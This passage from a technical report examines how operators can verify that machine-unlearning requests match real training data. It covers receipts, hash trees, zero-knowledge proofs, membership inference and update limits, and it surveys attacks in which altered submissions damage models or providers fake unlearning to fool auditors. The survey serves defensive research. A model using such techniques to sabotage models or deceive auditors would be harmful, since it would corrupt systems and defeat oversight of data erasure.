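and signs t. To have the photograph unlearned, the contributor sends in the record number, pixel values, label and signature. The operator recomputes t from what it received and verifies the signature. If the contributor has changed a pixel or the label, t is different and the signature is invalid. If the signature is valid, the operator computes the unlearning step from the same values that it has just verified.

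With Ed25519, a common signature scheme, a signature takes 64 bytes and the public key 32. The operator also needs a list of the record numbers it has already unlearned, so that a contributor can't use the same receipt twice. In the linear model described earlier, subtracting a record a second time leaves −y·x in the model, as if the developer had trained on the photograph with the opposite label.

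A receipt proves only that the developer signed a record. If the developer issues receipts on arrival and later discards blurry pictures, some people will hold valid receipts for pictures that were never used for training. The developer should therefore sign receipts only after finalizing the training set. A dishonest developer could also sign an altered copy years later. Ma and colleagues already consider a developer who sells information about the training data to an attacker, and the receipts would be worthless if that developer also sold signatures.

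No published unlearning system seems to use such receipts. In the closest proposal, Eisenhofer and colleagues remark that a server could train and unlearn inside trusted hardware (a protected part of a processor) and return a signed digest to the user. They caution that this requires trusting the manufacturer, that such hardware has limited memory and may not suit computations on graphics processors, and that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from it indirectly, for example by timing its operations.

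### Proving membership with a hash tree

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the developer commit to the whole training set with a single hash. Adding a record afterwards would change that hash.

Suppose the training set has eight records, z₁ to z₈, each consisting of a picture and its label. The developer hashes each record to get a₁ to a₈, and then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left:

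- b₁ = h(a₁, a₂), b₂ = h(a₃, a₄), b₃ = h(a₅, a₆), b₄ = h(a₇, a₈)
- c₁ = h(b₁, b₂), c₂ = h(b₃, b₄)
- root = h(c₁, c₂)

The operator keeps the root. The contributor of z₆ keeps the record and three hashes: a₅, b₄ and c₁. To request unlearning, the contributor sends all of these, and the operator works its way up the tree:

1. It hashes the submitted record to get a₆.
2. It hashes a₅ and a₆ together to get b₃.
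3. It hashes b₃ and b₄ together to get c₂.
4. It hashes c₁ and c₂ together and compares the result with the root.

If the contributor has altered the picture, step 1 gives a different a₆, and the error carries through to the last step. The contributor could still reach the correct root only by finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is practically impossible for SHA-256.

Each additional level doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so 30 levels are enough for 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. The proof for one record among a billion therefore consists of 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Checking it takes 31 hash computations, including the one for the record itself.

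The developer has to hash records differently from pairs of hashes, for example by putting a 0 in front of records and a 1 in front of pairs. Otherwise somebody could submit a₅ and a₆ joined together as a record. The developer should also add a random value to each record before hashing it. The proof for z₆ contains a₅, the hash of another contributor's record, and without the random value whoever receives it could test guesses about that record. Each contributor keeps their own random value and sends it with the request, so the operator doesn't have to search for the right one, as it would with a salted hash table.

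If the developer deletes z₆ from the tree, a₆, b₃, c₂ and the root all change, and everyone else's proof contains exactly one outdated hash. It is simpler to keep the original root and a list of the records already unlearned. At one bit per record, the list takes 125 megabytes for a billion records.

A tree protects better than receipts against a developer who changes the data later, provided the operator obtained the root before any requests arrived. But the developer can't give contributors their proofs until the training set is complete, whereas it can issue receipts one at a time. Neither method proves that the developer trained on the records.

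### What do published cryptographic proofs guarantee?

An operator that trained the model itself already knows which data it used and needs only a hash tree to check that submitted data match. The problem arises when a separate host has to rely on the developer's word about the training data. Researchers have developed ways to prove what a model was trained on, but usually to protect users or regulators against a dishonest operator, so the guarantees don't always cover a dishonest requester.

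Eisenhofer and colleagues assume that the server may pretend to unlearn data, either to save money or to keep the model accurate. The server therefore has to prove that it trained the model on a particular dataset, that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure, and that the deleted record isn't in the new dataset. It hashes each record together with the user's identity and the label, and keeps separate lists of hashes for the training data and the unlearned data. The proofs prevent the server from adding a deleted record back later.

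However, the protocol doesn't appear to check that the submitted data match the training data. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' published unlearning procedure, the server removes the hashes of the submitted records from the training list and appends them to the unlearned list. The procedure doesn't require the hashes to have been on the training list, and removing an absent item from a list changes nothing. If a user submitted an altered picture, the server could run gradient ascent on it and still produce a valid proof. The user would also receive a correct proof that the altered picture isn't in the training data, while the original stayed there. Requiring the submitted hashes to be on the training list would close this gap, and the proof already takes that list as an input.

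The gap does no harm in amnesiac unlearning, one of the methods the protocol includes. During training, the server saves the change that each record makes to the parameters, and it later subtracts the saved changes to unlearn the record. An altered record has no saved changes to subtract. Keeping these changes in place of the original data would take far more storage, because each change is as large as the model. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, the server would need to store about 45 megabytes per record for each pass through the data, compared with 3 kilobytes for a CIFAR-10 picture.

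The proofs are slow to produce and verify. For a linear model trained on 100 records with 10 values each, the server took 4 minutes 32 seconds to prove the training, and a user took 1 minute 36 seconds to verify the proof. Proving the removal of ten records took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning and 53 seconds with a form of gradient ascent. For a neural network with only four hidden neurons, the training proof took 24 minutes. Eisenhofer and colleagues found that proving time grows in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, proving the training of a linear model on CIFAR-10 would take about 16 months.

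*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a faster method with weaker guarantees. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. The auditor reruns a few stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the saved copies. Because a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen, its performance on the claimed data also helps the auditor tell whether the developer trained on them at that point in the training. The checks can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original training run.

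Choi and colleagues say their methods are not provably secure and will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few examples. This makes them unsuitable for checking unlearning requests, which may concern only a few examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the methods also don't apply when the developer doesn't know all the data before training, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. Still, an auditor who already has the training data could compute the root of the hash tree and pass only the root to the host. The host would then at least know that the root belongs to a dataset that passed the audit.

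Newer systems aim for exact guarantees without showing anyone the data. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model. A commitment hides its contents and prevents the developer from changing them later. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents such proofs for a method based on decision trees, requires that anyone who produces a valid proof know a dataset from which the training procedure yields the committed model. Combined with a proof that the submission is in the committed dataset, this would let the host link the submission to the model's training data.

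The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could provide both parts. The developer commits to the dataset and the model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can then ask for the result of any function of the committed data, again with a proof, and this could include checking whether a given record is in the dataset. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, the data owner, a bank, also makes a commitment. It publishes a commitment to its authorised records before training, and an auditor later verifies how far they overlap with the developer's dataset. If the bank altered its records in the meantime, they would no longer match its commitment. The thesis's system handles only linear and logistic regression.

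Wang and colleagues address malicious requesters most directly. They assume that data owners may submit modified data or ask for deletions to damage the model. An owner therefore sends only the positions of their records in the committed dataset. The developer assigns each record a bit, bᵢ, which is 1 to keep the record and 0 to remove it, and retrains the model with the gradient

(1/N̂) · Σ bᵢ · ∇ℓ(θ; zᵢ), where N̂ is the number of records with bᵢ = 1

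A zero bit removes the record's contribution, and no choice of bits can introduce a new picture. To stop the developer from restoring a record later, the system multiplies the new bits by those from the previous round, so a zero stays zero. However, the developer has to keep the original data for retraining.

Wang and colleagues timed the proof of a single training step on 50 records, using a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. The 192-byte proof took 0.94 seconds to produce and 0.2 seconds to verify. At that speed, proving one pass over 50,000 records would take about 16 minutes, but that estimate is for records with four values, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Their system avoids a weakness in Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, where the proof that a record is on the unlearned list can contain a hash for every later entry. For a list of a million entries,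 that is up to 32 megabytes, whereas a hash tree would need 640 bytes.

For some simple models, the developer doesn't have to prove each training step. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) considers models whose error, as a function of the parameters, is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The developer commits to every training example and label before learning which ones it has to forget. After unlearning, it proves that the gradient on the retain set is no larger than a small number Δ. If λ measures how steeply the bowl curves, the parameters are then within Δ/λ of the lowest point, however the developer computed them. The error of a neural network generally doesn't have this shape.

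Other systems rely on someone else to verify the connection to the training data. In *ZK-APEX* (2025), a user's device unlearns data from its own personalised model and proves that it followed the provider's instructions. The proof assumes that a valid commitment to the original model already exists, for example from a separate proof of training.

Proofs for larger models are becoming feasible. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers additional training that changes only small components added to a language model. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds on average, so one machine would take about two days to prove 10,000 steps in sequence. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took less than a fifth of a second to verify. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) avoids proving each step by certifying the outcome of training from a single evaluation of the model. It handles models with about a hundred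 times as many parameters as the largest model handled by the earlier systems in its comparison. But an unlearning operator needs to know whether one particular photograph was in the training data, and a certificate of the outcome seems unlikely to show that.

### Storage and the duty to limit it

The table compares what an operator has to store for a billion images of 100 kilobytes each.

| What the operator keeps | Size | What the requester has to supply |
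|---|---|---|
| Original images | 100 TB | a record number or a recognisable copy |
| One hash per image | 32 GB | the exact data |
| A complete hash tree | 64 GB | the exact data |
| Only the root of the tree | 32 bytes | the exact data and a 960-byte proof |
| Only a public key for receipts | 32 bytes | the exact data and a 64-byte signature |

The originals take up about 3,000 times as much space as the hashes. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing the originals would cost 2,000 dollars a month and storing the hashes would cost 64 cents. Cost alone is a weak reason to delete the originals, because 2,000 dollars a month is little for a company that can afford to train a model on a billion images.

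Data protection law is a stronger reason. Article 5 of the GDPR generally allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require. Keeping everyone's photographs so that a few people can later have theirs unlearned fits poorly with this rule. CNIL doesn't require organisations to keep photographs for this purpose if they can't identify the people in their training data. A leak of the photographs would also do much more harm than a leak of hashes.

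The argument for deletion is weaker if the developer needs the originals anyway, for instance to train the next version of the model. Using them for unlearning then requires no extra storage. The developer can also keep them in a separate archive and give the host access to one record per request. After unlearning a record, the operator also has to delete the archived copy.

If the developer deletes the originals, people's requests depend on files they may have lost. For scraped pictures, the developer could store each picture's hash and web address, download the picture again when a request arrives, and unlearn it only if the hash still matches. At 100 bytes per address, the hashes and addresses of a billion images would take up about 132 gigabytes. This check would fail if the website had removed or re-compressed the picture, and people who want a photograph erased from a model have often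 already had it taken down from the web.

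## Can the model itself reveal that a submission was altered?

An operator that holds no training record, hash or receipt can still use the model to test a submission. Before unlearning, it can check whether the model responds to the submission as it does to training data. It can also run the unlearning on a copy of the model and measure the damage to the copy. These tests detect some altered submissions, but they can't establish that a submission is identical to a training record.

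### Membership inference as a check

Models often behave differently on their training data than on new data. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) uses this difference to infer whether an example was in the training set. An operator could apply the same kind of test to submissions and accept only those it classifies as training data.

The simplest test sets a threshold τ on the model's error ℓ. The operator accepts a submission with input x and label y if

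ℓ(θ; x, y) ≤ τ

The survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) describes a test of this type that requires knowing the model's average error on its training data. A host could get that number from the developer without receiving any personal data.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the model is θ = (1, 1) and the training example is (1, 0) with the label 0.8. The prediction is 1, so the error (half the squared difference) is 0.02. If τ is 0.05, the operator rejects the altered upload (1, 0.3), which has an error of 0.125. But the upload (0.7, 0.3) also gives the prediction 1 and the error 0.02, so it passes. Unlearning it moves θ to (1.07, 1.03) instead of the correct (1.1, 1).

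The threshold offers some protection. In this model, the gradient is the input multiplied by the difference between prediction and label, so an upload with a low error can't cause a very long step unless its input values are large. The step can still go in the wrong direction.

Huang and colleagues didn't test this kind of check, since all six of their checks compare pictures with each other. Their attack searched for harmful pixels without limiting the model's error, so many of the altered pictures may have had an unusually high error. An attacker who knew about the threshold could restrict the search to pictures whose error stays below it.

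### The likelihood-ratio test

A single threshold treats all examples alike. An easy picture can have a low error even if the developer never used it, and a hard one can have a high error even after training. Tao and Shokri (2024), in *Range Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the standard remedy, which compares two explanations of the model:

P(θ | s is in the training set) / P(θ | s is not in the training set)

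A large ratio favours membership. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate them with reference models. They can train some models with the example s and others without it, and compare the errors on s. Ye, Maddi and Murakonda (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, found that reference models help testers identify more members at the same false-alarm rate.

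Suppose the error on s is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.6 in models trained with s, a mean of 1.2 in models trained without it, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the operator's model has an error of 0.7 on s, the ratio is about 20, so the error is much more likely if the model was trained with s. At an error of 1.0, the ratio is about 0.22, so the error is more likely if the model was trained without s.

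To train reference models, the operator needs data similar to the training set, which a host that received only the finished model may not have. The operator also needs to know how the developer trained the model. Tao and Shokri note that this requirement and the cost often made the original form of membership inference infeasible.

### Can it recognise a perturbed copy?

An altered copy is by definition not a member of the training set, so a perfect membership test would reject it. In an example from Tao and Shokri, flipping a photograph of a dog from left to right reduced its membership score from a high value to zero. Across all their pictures, flipping reduced the AUROC by 20 per cent.

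These results are less encouraging for an operator than they look. Flipping a picture changes most of its pixel values, whereas a perturbation may change each value only slightly. Tao and Shokri found that membership tests got worse as the tested examples moved further from the training data, which suggests that a very close copy behaves much like the original. The classifier in the dog example was also trained without flipped pictures, but many developers train on flipped versions too, and a flipped copy is then part of the training data.

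The likelihood-ratio test has a further problem with perturbed copies. Its reference models are trained either with s or without it. If s is an altered copy of z, the operator's model was trained on z, and neither group of reference models represents that case. The operator would need z to train reference models for it, and if it had z, it could simply compare the two files.

Another test measures the model's error on inputs close to the submission. *MIST* (2023) describes a version in which the tester adds random noise to the submitted picture many times and counts how often the error rises. If it nearly always rises, the tester concludes that the picture was in the training set, because training should leave each example near a low point of the error.

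Even under ideal conditions, this test would hardly notice a small alteration. Suppose that the error around a CIFAR-10 picture z is exactly the squared distance from z. An altered copy s lies at a distance r from z, and the tester adds noise n with a length of r/10. The error then changes by

‖n‖² + 2⟨s − z, n⟩

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The inner product is therefore usually too small to cancel ‖n‖². The error rises for about 99.7 per cent of the noisy copies of s and for all the noisy copies of z.

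Tao and Shokri propose a test for whether any training example lies within a chosen distance of a picture. This is useful for privacy because a slightly different photograph can reveal the same things about a person. As a check on submissions, it would accept altered copies, as a tolerant check does, because they are still close to the originals.

### How often would the check be wrong?

There seem to be no published error rates from 2025 or 2026 for telling a training example from a slightly altered copy of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *SMS* that membership inference usually gives only "a rough prediction" because examples outside a training set often resemble those in it.

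A test with a good AUROC could still reject most genuine submissions and accept many altered ones. In the example with average errors of 0.6 and 1.2, the AUROC is 0.98. To accept at most one in 1,000 submissions unrelated to the training set, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 0.58, which rejects 54 per cent of the genuine submissions. If slightly altered copies have an average error of 0.7, the same threshold accepts 28 per cent of them.

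An attacker can also interfere before training. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) studies people who plant data in public sources that developers later use. By changing the other training data, they can make a membership test misclassify a non-member as a member, or the reverse. This matters for an unlearning service because the people who can submit requests are often the ones who supplied the data.

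### Testing the updated model

An operator can also ignore where the data came from and measure what unlearning them would do. In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the host has a test set, so it can run the unlearning on a copy of the model before changing the one in service. With A for overall accuracy and A_c for accuracy on class c, it accepts the new parameters θ′ if

A(θ) − A(θ′) ≤ a, and A_c(θ) − A_c(θ′) ≤ b for every class c

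Otherwise it discards the copy. This would have stopped the most damaging submissions by Huang and colleagues, which reduced test accuracy from about 87 per cent to below 4 per cent.

The limit for each class is meant to catch damage like that from Hu and colleagues' altered apple pictures, which hardly changed overall accuracy. But small samples make each class's accuracy noisy. With 100 test pictures of apples and an accuracy of 54 per cent, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance alone would often breach a tight limit.

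Damage can also be narrower than a class. An attacker might target one person, or portraits taken in poor light. The operator would notice this only if it had suitable test pictures and knew to examine them separately.

Honest requests can lower accuracy too. Unlearning Hu and colleagues' genuine aeroplane pictures lowered the model's accuracy on aeroplanes by about 6 points, so a limit of 5 points of lost accuracy per class would have blocked that request. A limit of 10 would have allowed it and still caught the altered version, but it would also have allowed an attack that lowered accuracy by 9 points.

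Strictly, the unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without the forget set, since the retrained model may also be less accurate than the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, point out that data owners who test a model after unlearning don't have this retrained model. A host without the training data doesn't have it either. If the host cancels an honest update because accuracy fell, the person's data remain in the model and the duty to erase them still applies.

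Repeated requests are another difficulty. Suppose the operator compares each new model with the previous one and allows each request to lower accuracy by up to 1 point. Twenty requests that each lower it by 0.9 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by 18. The operator can prevent this by always comparing with the original model and limiting the total loss to, for example, 2 points. But then an attacker can use up the limit with three requests, and the operator would have to refuse any later honest request that lowers accuracy at all.

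If the operator processes requests in batches, it has to find out which request caused a loss. When only one request did, the operator can split the batch in half, test one half, and continue with whichever half contains that request. For 128 requests, this takes seven rounds. This method doesn't work if several requests are harmful only in combination.

### Limiting the size of the update

Instead of cancelling a harmful update, the operator can shorten it. If the unlearning step is u and the longest permitted step is C, the operator applies

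min(1, C/‖u‖) · u

In the two-parameter example, the correct step is (0.1, 0), which has length 0.1. The altered upload (1, 0.3) gives the step (0.25, 0.075), which has length 0.26. If C is 0.1, the operator shortens this step to about (0.096, 0.029). The second parameter still moves when it should not, but by less than half as much as before.

A limit on length gives little protection when an alteration mainly changes direction. In the linear model with 400 training examples, the attacker needed 40 altered copies with perturbations of length 0.5. If the operator shortened every submitted example to its normal length of 1, the attacker would need about 46 copies.

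Limits on step length might work better against the attack by Huang and colleagues. Their model already classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly, so genuine pictures should produce short steps, and a much longer one would stand out. They don't seem to have tested such a limit, and an attacker could search for the most harmful submission within it. When Huang and colleagues ran their attack within a limit on changes to the pixels, it lost less than a tenth of its effect.

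A tight limit also slows down honest unlearning. Unusual examples that the model predicts poorly tend to have large gradients, so the operator might remove only part of their influence.

Few researchers have tested defences that screen requests or updates. Apart from the six picture comparisons by Huang and colleagues, the published tests against altered requests seem to come from federated learning. According to *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), filtering out suspicious forget sets is unlikely to do much against requests that contain only unaltered data.

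### Federated learning

In federated learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each client (a bank, for example) downloads the current model, trains it on its own records and sends the change in the parameters to a central server. The server combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round. When a client asks to unlearn some records, it also sends an update rather than the records, so the server can't compare the records with anything unless the clients committed to their data beforehand.

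Chen, Lin and colleagues, in *FedMUA* (2025), studied what a dishonest client could do in this setting. In their example, several banks train a credit rating model, and one of them wants the model to give a low rating to a particular customer of another bank. The dishonest bank identifies which of its own records most help the model rate this customer correctly. It then alters their features to resemble the customer's and asks for them to be unlearned, so the model loses more information about the customer than it should. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters or the other banks' records.

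In the main experiments, two of the 10 or 20 clients were malicious, and their requests made up 0.3 per cent of the data. Chen and colleagues tried two federated unlearning methods and four ways of combining updates. The table gives the averages in per cent for data spread evenly among the clients. The last column shows the attack's success with the researchers' own defence added.

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Targets misclassified | With the defence |
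|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 87.7 | 87.7 | 91.2 | 35 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97.2 | 97.0 | 83.7 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 92.5 | 58 |

Ordinary unlearning caused the model to misclassify only 0.6 to 7.5 per cent of the targets. The attack was therefore highly effective but barely changed overall accuracy, so a server that tested only overall accuracy would probably have accepted the updates.

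Three of the four ways of combining updates are meant to withstand dishonest clients. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and Krum selects the client update closest to the others. With one of the unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 85 to 95 per cent of the time against these three, compared with 95 per cent against plain averaging.

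The attack was weaker in some other conditions. When the clients had different kinds of data, average success fell to 49 per cent on MNIST and 70 per cent on Purchase. On actual credit records it was 55 per cent, though the model was only about 56 per cent accurate to begin with. A single attacker among 20 clients succeeded in about 10 per cent of cases on MNIST but in more than 60 per cent on CIFAR-10. Success also fell sharply when the two attackers were part of a much larger group.

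Malicious clients sent larger updates in the early rounds, so the defence has the server flag updates whose size is above the upper quartile and multiply them by a fixed number, such as 0.1. This takes little computation, and it worked better than the two existing defences that Chen and colleagues adapted for comparison. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered examples to the training data, left the attack's success at 65 per cent even when 90 per cent of the examples were altered. An anomaly detector reduced the attack's success by only 20 per cent on average.

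However, the attack still succeeded against more than half of the CIFAR-10 targets with the defence in place. The rule also affects honest clients, because a quarter of updates always lie above the upper quartile. With 20 clients, the server would shrink five updates even if nobody was attacking. An honest unlearning request might produce a large update, and shrinking it to a tenth could leave much of the data's influence in place. Chen and colleagues measured the attack's success under the defence, but not how completely honest requests were carried out. They also didn't test attackers who keep their updates small to avoid the rule.

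According to Chen and colleagues, repeating the attack while the model and the data stay the same is like submitting more malicious requests at once. They add that in a live system, the attack's effect may fade with repetition because the attacker's most useful records have already been removed.

### Why erasure verification answers a different question

An operator might hope to use the many published tests for erasure verification to check submissions. But these tests look for the influence of a known forget set in the updated model. Xue and colleagues write such a test as

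V(θ′, F) = 1 if the test finds no remaining influence of F, and 0 otherwise

The test takes the forget set F as an input. In this setup, the data owner specifies F, the model provider unlearns it, and an auditor, who can also be the owner, examines the result. The test checks the provider's work and assumes that the owner named the right data.

If the owner submits an altered copy, the auditor's test can pass while the original stays in the model. The altered copy was never in the training set, so a perfect membership test would classify it as a non-member even if the operator had removed nothing.

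Zhang and colleagues examined a more demanding form of verification, in which the provider records every step of retraining so that someone else can repeat it. With dₜ for the data used in step t and g for the update rule, a valid record has to satisfy

- ‖θₜ − g(θₜ₋₁, dₜ)‖ ≤ ε, so repeating the step gives nearly the recorded parameters
- dₜ ∩ F = ∅, so the step uses nothing from the forget set

They showed that a dishonest provider can satisfy both conditions and keep much of what the model learned from the withdrawn data. The provider substitutes the most similar retained example from the same class each time the original training used a withdrawn example.

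A dishonest requester can undermine the second condition too, much as in Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol. If F contains only an altered copy of a photograph, the provider can train on the original at every step and still produce a valid record.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, also assume that the forget set is part of the training set and that the provider may be dishonest. They devised ways for a provider to change the model's answers while leaving its internal knowledge intact. When the request covers individual examples, a filter recognises the exact pictures in the request and returns answers that the model gave for pictures it never trained on. Tests of the model's answers failed to detect such tricks about 97 per cent of the time.

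Tao and Shokri mention that an auditor can get around simple filters of this kind by testing nearby pictures that the filters don't recognise. Altered copies can therefore help an auditor, even though they are dangerous when an operator unlearns them.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu instead compare the internal values of the old and new models. Their test measures four things for each forgotten example:

- which units in the network respond to it
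- how far its internal representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours have changed
- how well it still fits among similar examples

The test compares these four changes with those for retained examples, and at least two have to stand out. Average accuracy was 98.9 and 94.9 per cent in the two main groups of experiments, and the test rejected at least 99.5 per cent of the deceptive models.

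This is a considerable improvement for someone who distrusts the provider, but it has the same limitation as the older tests when used to check a submission. If an operator runs gradient ascent on an altered copy, the model's internal response to that copy should change. The test could then confirm that unlearning took place, but not that the copy matched a training record.

### EVE and honest users who alter their data

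Some users might alter their submissions for an honest reason: to verify that a server has unlearned their data, as *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes. *EVE* assumes that the server trained the model honestly but may later hide certain outputs and only pretend to unlearn.

The user chooses some test pictures that the model has never seen but classifies correctly. They then perturb the data they want to withdraw so that unlearning the perturbed copies will make the model misclassify the test pictures. After the server reports that it has finished, the user sends it the test pictures. If the model now gets them wrong, the server must have used the submission. Wang, Tian and colleagues keep the perturbations small so that the server will have difficulty telling the submission from an ordinary request.

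The method also includes a statistical test. With K classes, random guessing would be wrong with probability β = (K − 1)/K. If the model misclassifies a share α of m queries, the user concludes that unlearning took place when

√(m − 1) · (α − β) > t · √(α − α²)

where t depends on the confidence the user wants. The formula behaves oddly when every answer is wrong. The right-hand side is then zero, so two wrong answers are enough at any level of confidence. But with ten classes, random guessing would produce two wrong answers 81 per cent of the time, and it would take 29 in a row to bring that below 5 per cent. In practice this matters less, because the user picks test pictures that the original model classified confidently and would rarely get wrong.

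On four image collections, the model misclassified all the test pictures after unlearning. Overall accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and the procedure took 3 to 13 seconds. The withdrawn data made up 2 per cent of the training set in three of the collections and 0.6 per cent in the fourth. Wang, Tian and colleagues obtained the same 100 per cent misclassification with three approximate unlearning methods, none of which is plain gradient ascent. Their work is therefore also evidence that altered submissions can steer other kinds of unlearning, since a malicious user could choose the test pictures with a different aim. An operator that looked only at overall accuracy would have trouble telling the two users apart.

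EVE can't work if the operator checks that each upload exactly matches the training data. If z is the training picture and δ the perturbation, the operator computes h(z + δ), which differs from h(z) for any nonzero δ. The operator therefore rejects the upload, so the model stays the same and the user sees no sign of unlearning. The table shows what the user would conclude from each way of handling the request.

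| What the operator does | What it unlearns | Test pictures afterwards | User's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| computes the step from the upload | the perturbed copy | misclassified | the server unlearned the data |
| requires an exact hash match | nothing | classified correctly | the server cheated |
| unlearns the nearest stored record | the original | probably classified correctly | the server cheated |
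| only pretends to unlearn | nothing | classified correctly | the server cheated |

An operator that correctly finds and unlearns the original could thus look exactly like one that does nothing. Wang, Tian and colleagues acknowledge that EVE is suitable only for approximate unlearning. Smaller perturbations wouldn't resolve the conflict, because any change alters the hash, and EVE's signal weakens as the perturbation shrinks.

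Users can avoid the conflict by marking their data before training. In backdoor verification, they contribute some examples with a hidden pattern and a wrong label, and later check whether the model still responds to the pattern. Exact copies of these examples pass a hash check because the marked versions are in the training set. Wang, Zhang and colleagues object that unlearning the marked examples doesn't prove that the user's ordinary data are gone, since approximate unlearning methods remove the marked examples faster. They instead put a secret mark into each ordinary example and leave its label unchanged. Both methods require users to mark their data before they know whether they will want to withdraw them, a burden that EVE was meant to remove.

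## How does the check work for text and language models?

A picture usually enters training as one record, and its owner may still have the same file. Text is harder to match than pictures because developers clean and cut up documents before training on them. People may also ask an operator to unlearn a person, a fact or a book without submitting any text.

### What happens to a document before training

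To prepare web pages for a language model, a developer typically strips out menus and formatting, discards near-duplicate pages, and converts the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer then joins the documents into a long stream and cuts it into chunks of equal length. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) worked with the training data of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In the training stage they studied, each chunk was 4,096 tokens long, so a 10,000-token report was split across at least three chunks, while a short forum post could share one with other people's texts.

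A requester can't reproduce such a chunk, so hashes of chunks couldn't be used to check submissions. The developer would have to hash each document after cleaning it but before joining it to others. Running every submission through the same cleaning program would remove harmless differences, such as extra line breaks or curly quotation marks, but correcting a single typo would still change the hash.

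Some honest differences are much larger. Banaei and colleagues used two versions of scientific papers, one taken from LaTeX source files and the other from PDFs. The likelihood a model assigned to a text was enough alone to tell the versions apart with an AUROC of 0.84. An author who submits the PDF of a paper would therefore fail an exact check if the developer had trained on the LaTeX version.

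Removing duplicates causes another mismatch. If fifty newspapers printed the same agency report and the developer kept one copy, the other forty-nine might find no exact match for their article, even though the model learned that text.

### What counts as a match?

The answer depends on what the requester provides.

| Request | What the operator can compare | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
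| A complete document | its hash, after the same cleaning | whether other copies exist |
| An excerpt | hashes of single paragraphs, or a search of the stored texts | whose document contains the excerpt |
| The title of a book | nothing submitted | which editions, quotations and summaries to include |
| A person or a fact | nothing submitted | which of many documents to include |

Hashing paragraphs separately lets an honest requester pass the check with only part of a document. However, a language model predicts each token from those before it, so its error on a paragraph depends on the preceding text. An unlearning step computed from an isolated paragraph will therefore differ slightly from one computed with the paragraph in its original place.

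If a request names only a person or a book, the requester can't include altered data in it. The operator has to find or write the texts to unlearn, and may choose too few or too many.

It can be unclear whether a text is in the training set, even with full access to the set. Developers often count a text as present if it shares a sequence of a certain length with a training document. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared sequences of 50 characters and those of Llama 3 for shared sequences of eight tokens.

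Liu and colleagues tested such definitions by training models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, deleted them from the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of them. When they also deleted passages that only partly overlapped with these, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. Some of the passages that could still be completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others were easy to predict, such as counting sequences.

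An operator could match a submission perfectly to a training record, retrain without that record, and still have a model that reproduces the text, because other copies remain in the training data. To prevent this, the operator needs a loose comparison that finds those copies so it can unlearn them too.

### Comparing five-word sequences

A common way to find near-duplicates is to break each text into overlapping sequences of words. The sentence "the cat slept on the mat" contains two five-word sequences, "the cat slept on the" and "cat slept on the mat". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

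J = (number of sequences in both A and B) / (number in A or B or both)

It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common.

A document of 1,000 words has 996 five-word sequences. Suppose they are all different, and a requester changes 10 words that are far apart and not near either end. Each word belongs to five sequences, so 50 sequences change and 946 stay the same. The two versions together have 996 + 50 = 1,046 different sequences, which gives

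J = 946 / 1,046 ≈ 0.90

A check with an illustrative threshold of 0.8 would accept the altered document, and would still accept it with up to 22 such changes. It would also accept the document if the requester replaced a single passage of 106 words, because neighbouring words share most of their sequences. If the requester instead inserted 20 words far apart, 80 of the original sequences would disappear and 100 new ones would appear, leaving a similarity of 0.84.

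The same threshold is stricter for short texts. A 20-word post has only 16 sequences, and one typing error in the middle changes five of them. The similarity falls to 11/21, or 0.52, so the operator rejects a genuine copy.

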